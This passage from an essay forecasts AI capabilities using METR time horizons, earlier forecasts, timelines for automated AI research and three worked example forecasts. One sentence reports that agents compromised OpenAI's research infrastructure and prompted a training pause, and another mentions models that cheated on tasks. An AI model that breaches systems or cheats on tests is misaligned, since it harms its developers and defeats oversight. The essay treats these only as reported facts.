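Naam argues that all such extrapolations fail on real work. He converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, into time horizons. For the best model on 1 September 2026, this gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam uses the same models for both figures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

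Naam lists three objections from critics. The index may be a poor basis for the conversion. Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's, and Anthropic has not published comparable data. Some tasks in the internal data may also be impossible. If no one can fulfill 15% of requests, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

OpenAI's unaided success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports, allow a rough check. A curve of METR's kind through the middle of each group gives these time horizons:

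| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% is close to Naam's 12 minutes and, as he says, hardly changed in seven months. But the figure for 50% grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not far from METR's rate. These numbers are only approximate because the curve rests on two points per month, most of the results lie outside the range of the data, and the mix of tasks changed.

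This pattern could arise if many failures have causes unrelated to task length, such as impossible requests, vague instructions, or careless mistakes on easy work. The 80% figure matters most to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it, and Naam's pessimism is justified in that case. The rise from 13% to 35% on the longer tasks is more relevant to a forecast about rare success, because it shows how fast a low success rate can climb in real work.

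### Whether a task's features predict success

The six questions about a task, such as whether it has a check before the end, are based on the assumption that certain features make tasks easier or harder for AI. An analysis of METR's earlier tasks found little support for this assumption.

The analyst had GPT-5.4 explore each task's environment and grade the task on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether the score could rise in small steps, whether the task resembled common training tasks, and whether known methods were enough to solve it. For each task, the analyst then took the success rates of four models from late 2025 and early 2026 and subtracted the rate that METR's curve predicted for a task of that length. If a feature makes tasks easier for AI than other tasks of the same length, models should do better than predicted on the tasks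 that have it.

The analyst had named three features in advance as the most promising. Their effects were small and very uncertain, and one was the opposite of what the analyst expected. Among the other features, only one had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction: whether an agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of the three measures.

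This weakens any forecast that relies on a checklist. However, every task in METR's earlier set is scored automatically, and most come from programming, machine learning and security. The test therefore couldn't compare these with tasks that lack an automatic check, and it had no drug trials or live migrations to compare with ordinary software. GPT-5.4 may also have graded some features wrongly, and models that cheated scored zero even on tasks they might have been able to complete. The analyst still believes AI is much stronger on some kinds of task than on others.

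A forecaster can reasonably use the six questions to sort very different kinds of task. When comparing two software tasks of the same length, measured success rates are much better evidence than the answers to those questions.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In METR's original paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (March 2025) forecast that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. A working month is about 167 hours. The best models' time horizon would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to that length by July 2027 at the current rate, and by early 2028 even if the doubling time returned to seven months. The forecast is probably too cautious by about two years or more.

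AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, was too fast. It described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The estimate also depends on how they combine the predictions, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February.

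The table compares three shorter forecasts with METR's later estimates. Greenblatt discussed the first figure but did not predict it. The last column converts each error into months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, except in the first row, which gives the actual delay.

| Forecast | Predicted 50% time horizon | METR's estimate | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress in 2025, discussed by Greenblatt | 8 hours by August 2025 | About 2.3 hours | 6 months too early |
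| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | 3 months too late |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | 5 months too early |

Cotra's January forecast gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The November estimate fell at the edge of that range, although the forecast had looked badly wrong within weeks of being made. Cotra's March revision now looks further off than the original, even allowing for METR's change of tasks. The single noisy estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was weak grounds for raising the forecast fourfold.

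All of these errors are smaller than two doublings. But these forecasts describe averages over many tasks, so their accuracy doesn't show how well anyone can predict when models will first complete a particular task that they always fail. In the few examples of that kind, the first forecasts for Pokémon were too early, while a forecaster who relied on AI's record on famous open problems in mathematics would have predicted a date that was far too late.

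### Current forecasts of automated AI research

The best-known current forecasts concern AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision, which is a lower standard than replacing researchers altogether. OpenAI points to agents that succeed more often at harder tasks, and by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. But people still set its research priorities. Safety problems can also slow the work. In July the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure.

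The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, updates its forecasts every few months. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two main reasons for the move. His estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double fell from 5.5 months to 4, and the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at a success rate of 80%, fell from three years to one. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Kokotajlo based that change on his judgment of how impressive Opus 4.6 seemed, not on a measurement.

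By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the time horizon will come faster than the last. In the group's model, changing that assumption alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

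They now prefer to extrapolate *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, by estimating how quickly *u* − 1 doubles. For example, if *u* is 1.5 today and *u* − 1 doubles every six months, *u* will be 5 in 18 months. This avoids having to infer performance on real work from a benchmark, but *u* is hard to measure.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

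The group changed its mind because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation puts AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4. Much of the evidence that METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

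In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) draws a more limited conclusion. AI is better at research than he had thought and is improving faster, so full automation should come sooner. But he sees weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating by itself. A shortage of computing power might limit the experiments a company can run to test ideas, however many AI researchers it has. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, which require still more computing power.

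Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that models can go quickly from no successes to many on hard problems that have an excellent verifier. It is weaker evidence about choosing research directions, because a proof checker can't assess whether a question is worth asking.

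The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published later in November, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His median date for full automation is 2040. The milestones differ too much for a direct comparison. Even allowing for that, well-informed people disagree by about a decade, so a forecast for independent AI research needs a wide range.

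### Three worked forecasts

The dates below are illustrations of the procedure as of December 2026. Another forecaster could follow the same steps and arrive at different ones.

| Task | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week software migration | March 2027 | October 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| Independent month-long AI research project | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 | 2036 |
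| Laboratory discovery that leads to a drug | 2031 | 2034 | 2041 |

#### A software migration

The task is to move a company's order system to a new language and database, which would take one expert about 320 hours. The agents have a working copy of the old system and a year of recorded orders. To succeed, they must work without human help and produce a system that treats every recorded order exactly as the old one did, passes hidden tests and completes a rehearsal of the switch-over. The forecast is for the date when the best public model succeeds in half of its attempts across 20 such projects.

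In the tests by Desai and colleagues, no AI system succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts at software projects of 40 to 400 hours. Success is therefore uncommon but not extremely rare. Every remedy is also available, since the old software provides checks, developers can save the project at any point, and companies would pay for the result.

METR's time horizons are a suitable reference class. The time horizon has to double three times to go from 40 hours to 320, which gives a date of October 2027 at the current rate. The early date assumes that precise checks make the migration as easy as a METR task a quarter of its length, so one doubling is enough. The late date assumes that the doubling time returns to seven months and that METR's time horizons are too long by a factor of 2.3.

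Signs that would bring the dates forward:

- Agents complete most migrations that would take a person one or two weeks.
- Most of one model's near-misses on longer migrations become passes with the next model.
- Scores on the hidden tests rise as fast as scores on the visible ones.

If two successive models fail at the same stage, the median date should move about a year later. The forecast applies only if the old system can run alongside the new one, because otherwise the rehearsal would be almost the only check.

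#### An independent AI research project

An agent receives a broad field, such as making training more efficient, and a fixed computing budget. It has to choose a question, run the experiments and write up a result that would take a competent researcher about a month. A panel of experts reads its papers mixed with papers by people, without knowing which are which. The agent succeeds when the panel accepts its papers as often as it accepts those of competent researchers.

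The main obstacle is checking the agent's work, because experts can't judge enough papers to train it. The current success rate is probably low, since none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any of its much shorter tasks. Demonstrations help more with running experiments than with choosing them. However, the incentive is very strong, because every leading AI company wants this ability.

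No past task is a good reference class, so this range relies on the forecasts above. The early date allows for the AI Futures Project being right. The median is nine months after OpenAI's target because OpenAI's researcher would have human supervision, unlike the one forecast here. The late date allows for a world like the one Erdil expects.

Early signs to watch for:

- Experts judge some AI-designed evaluations useful. In METR's November test, Newsroom America reports, they judged none so.
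- Models get better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research taste with that of human experts, found that one of its two main measures began to rise faster in December 2025. The same change in the other measure could be due to chance.
- High-level planning grows from a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.
- Fewer than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI involve human intervention.

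The first two matter more than the others because agents could become much better at delegated tasks without getting better at choosing what to study.

#### A laboratory discovery

An AI system chooses a new protein as the target for a drug, designs the molecule and plans the experiments. People carry out the physical work and can veto anything unsafe, but they don't choose between scientific options. The system succeeds when the drug passes a phase 2 trial. Unlike the other two forecasts, this one is for a first success, because measuring a success rate would take decades.

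The obstacle here is that each attempt is slow and expensive. Rentosertib took nearly four years to go from candidate drug to its first results in patients. If the earlier work takes a year, a project that starts in January 2027 would have its first patient results around the beginning of 2032, or in 2031 if everything goes unusually well.

The reference class is drug development in general. By the BIO report's figures, a drug that enters human trials has about a 15% chance of passing both phase 1 and phase 2. If five such projects start by the beginning of 2029 and their results are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one succeeds by 2034. If fifteen start by 2036, the chance by 2041 is 91%. The forecast is sensitive to the number of projects, which is a guess.

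A model that found the molecule overnight would bring the date forward by less than a year. Better choices would matter more, because raising the chance of passing both phases from 15% to 30% would give five projects an 83% chance of at least one success.

The early signs differ from those for software, since there is no rising score to follow:

- Companies register trials of drugs for which an AI system made the scientific choices. Their number sets a limit on how soon a success can come.
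- Models' written predictions of animal results, made before the experiments, are more accurate than those of experts.
- AI-chosen drugs pass phase 2 clearly more often than the usual 29%. It would take dozens of trials to establish this.
- Regulators accept an early measurement, such as a blood test, as evidence that a drug will help patients. This could shorten each trial and would move the dates more than any improvement in the models' speed.
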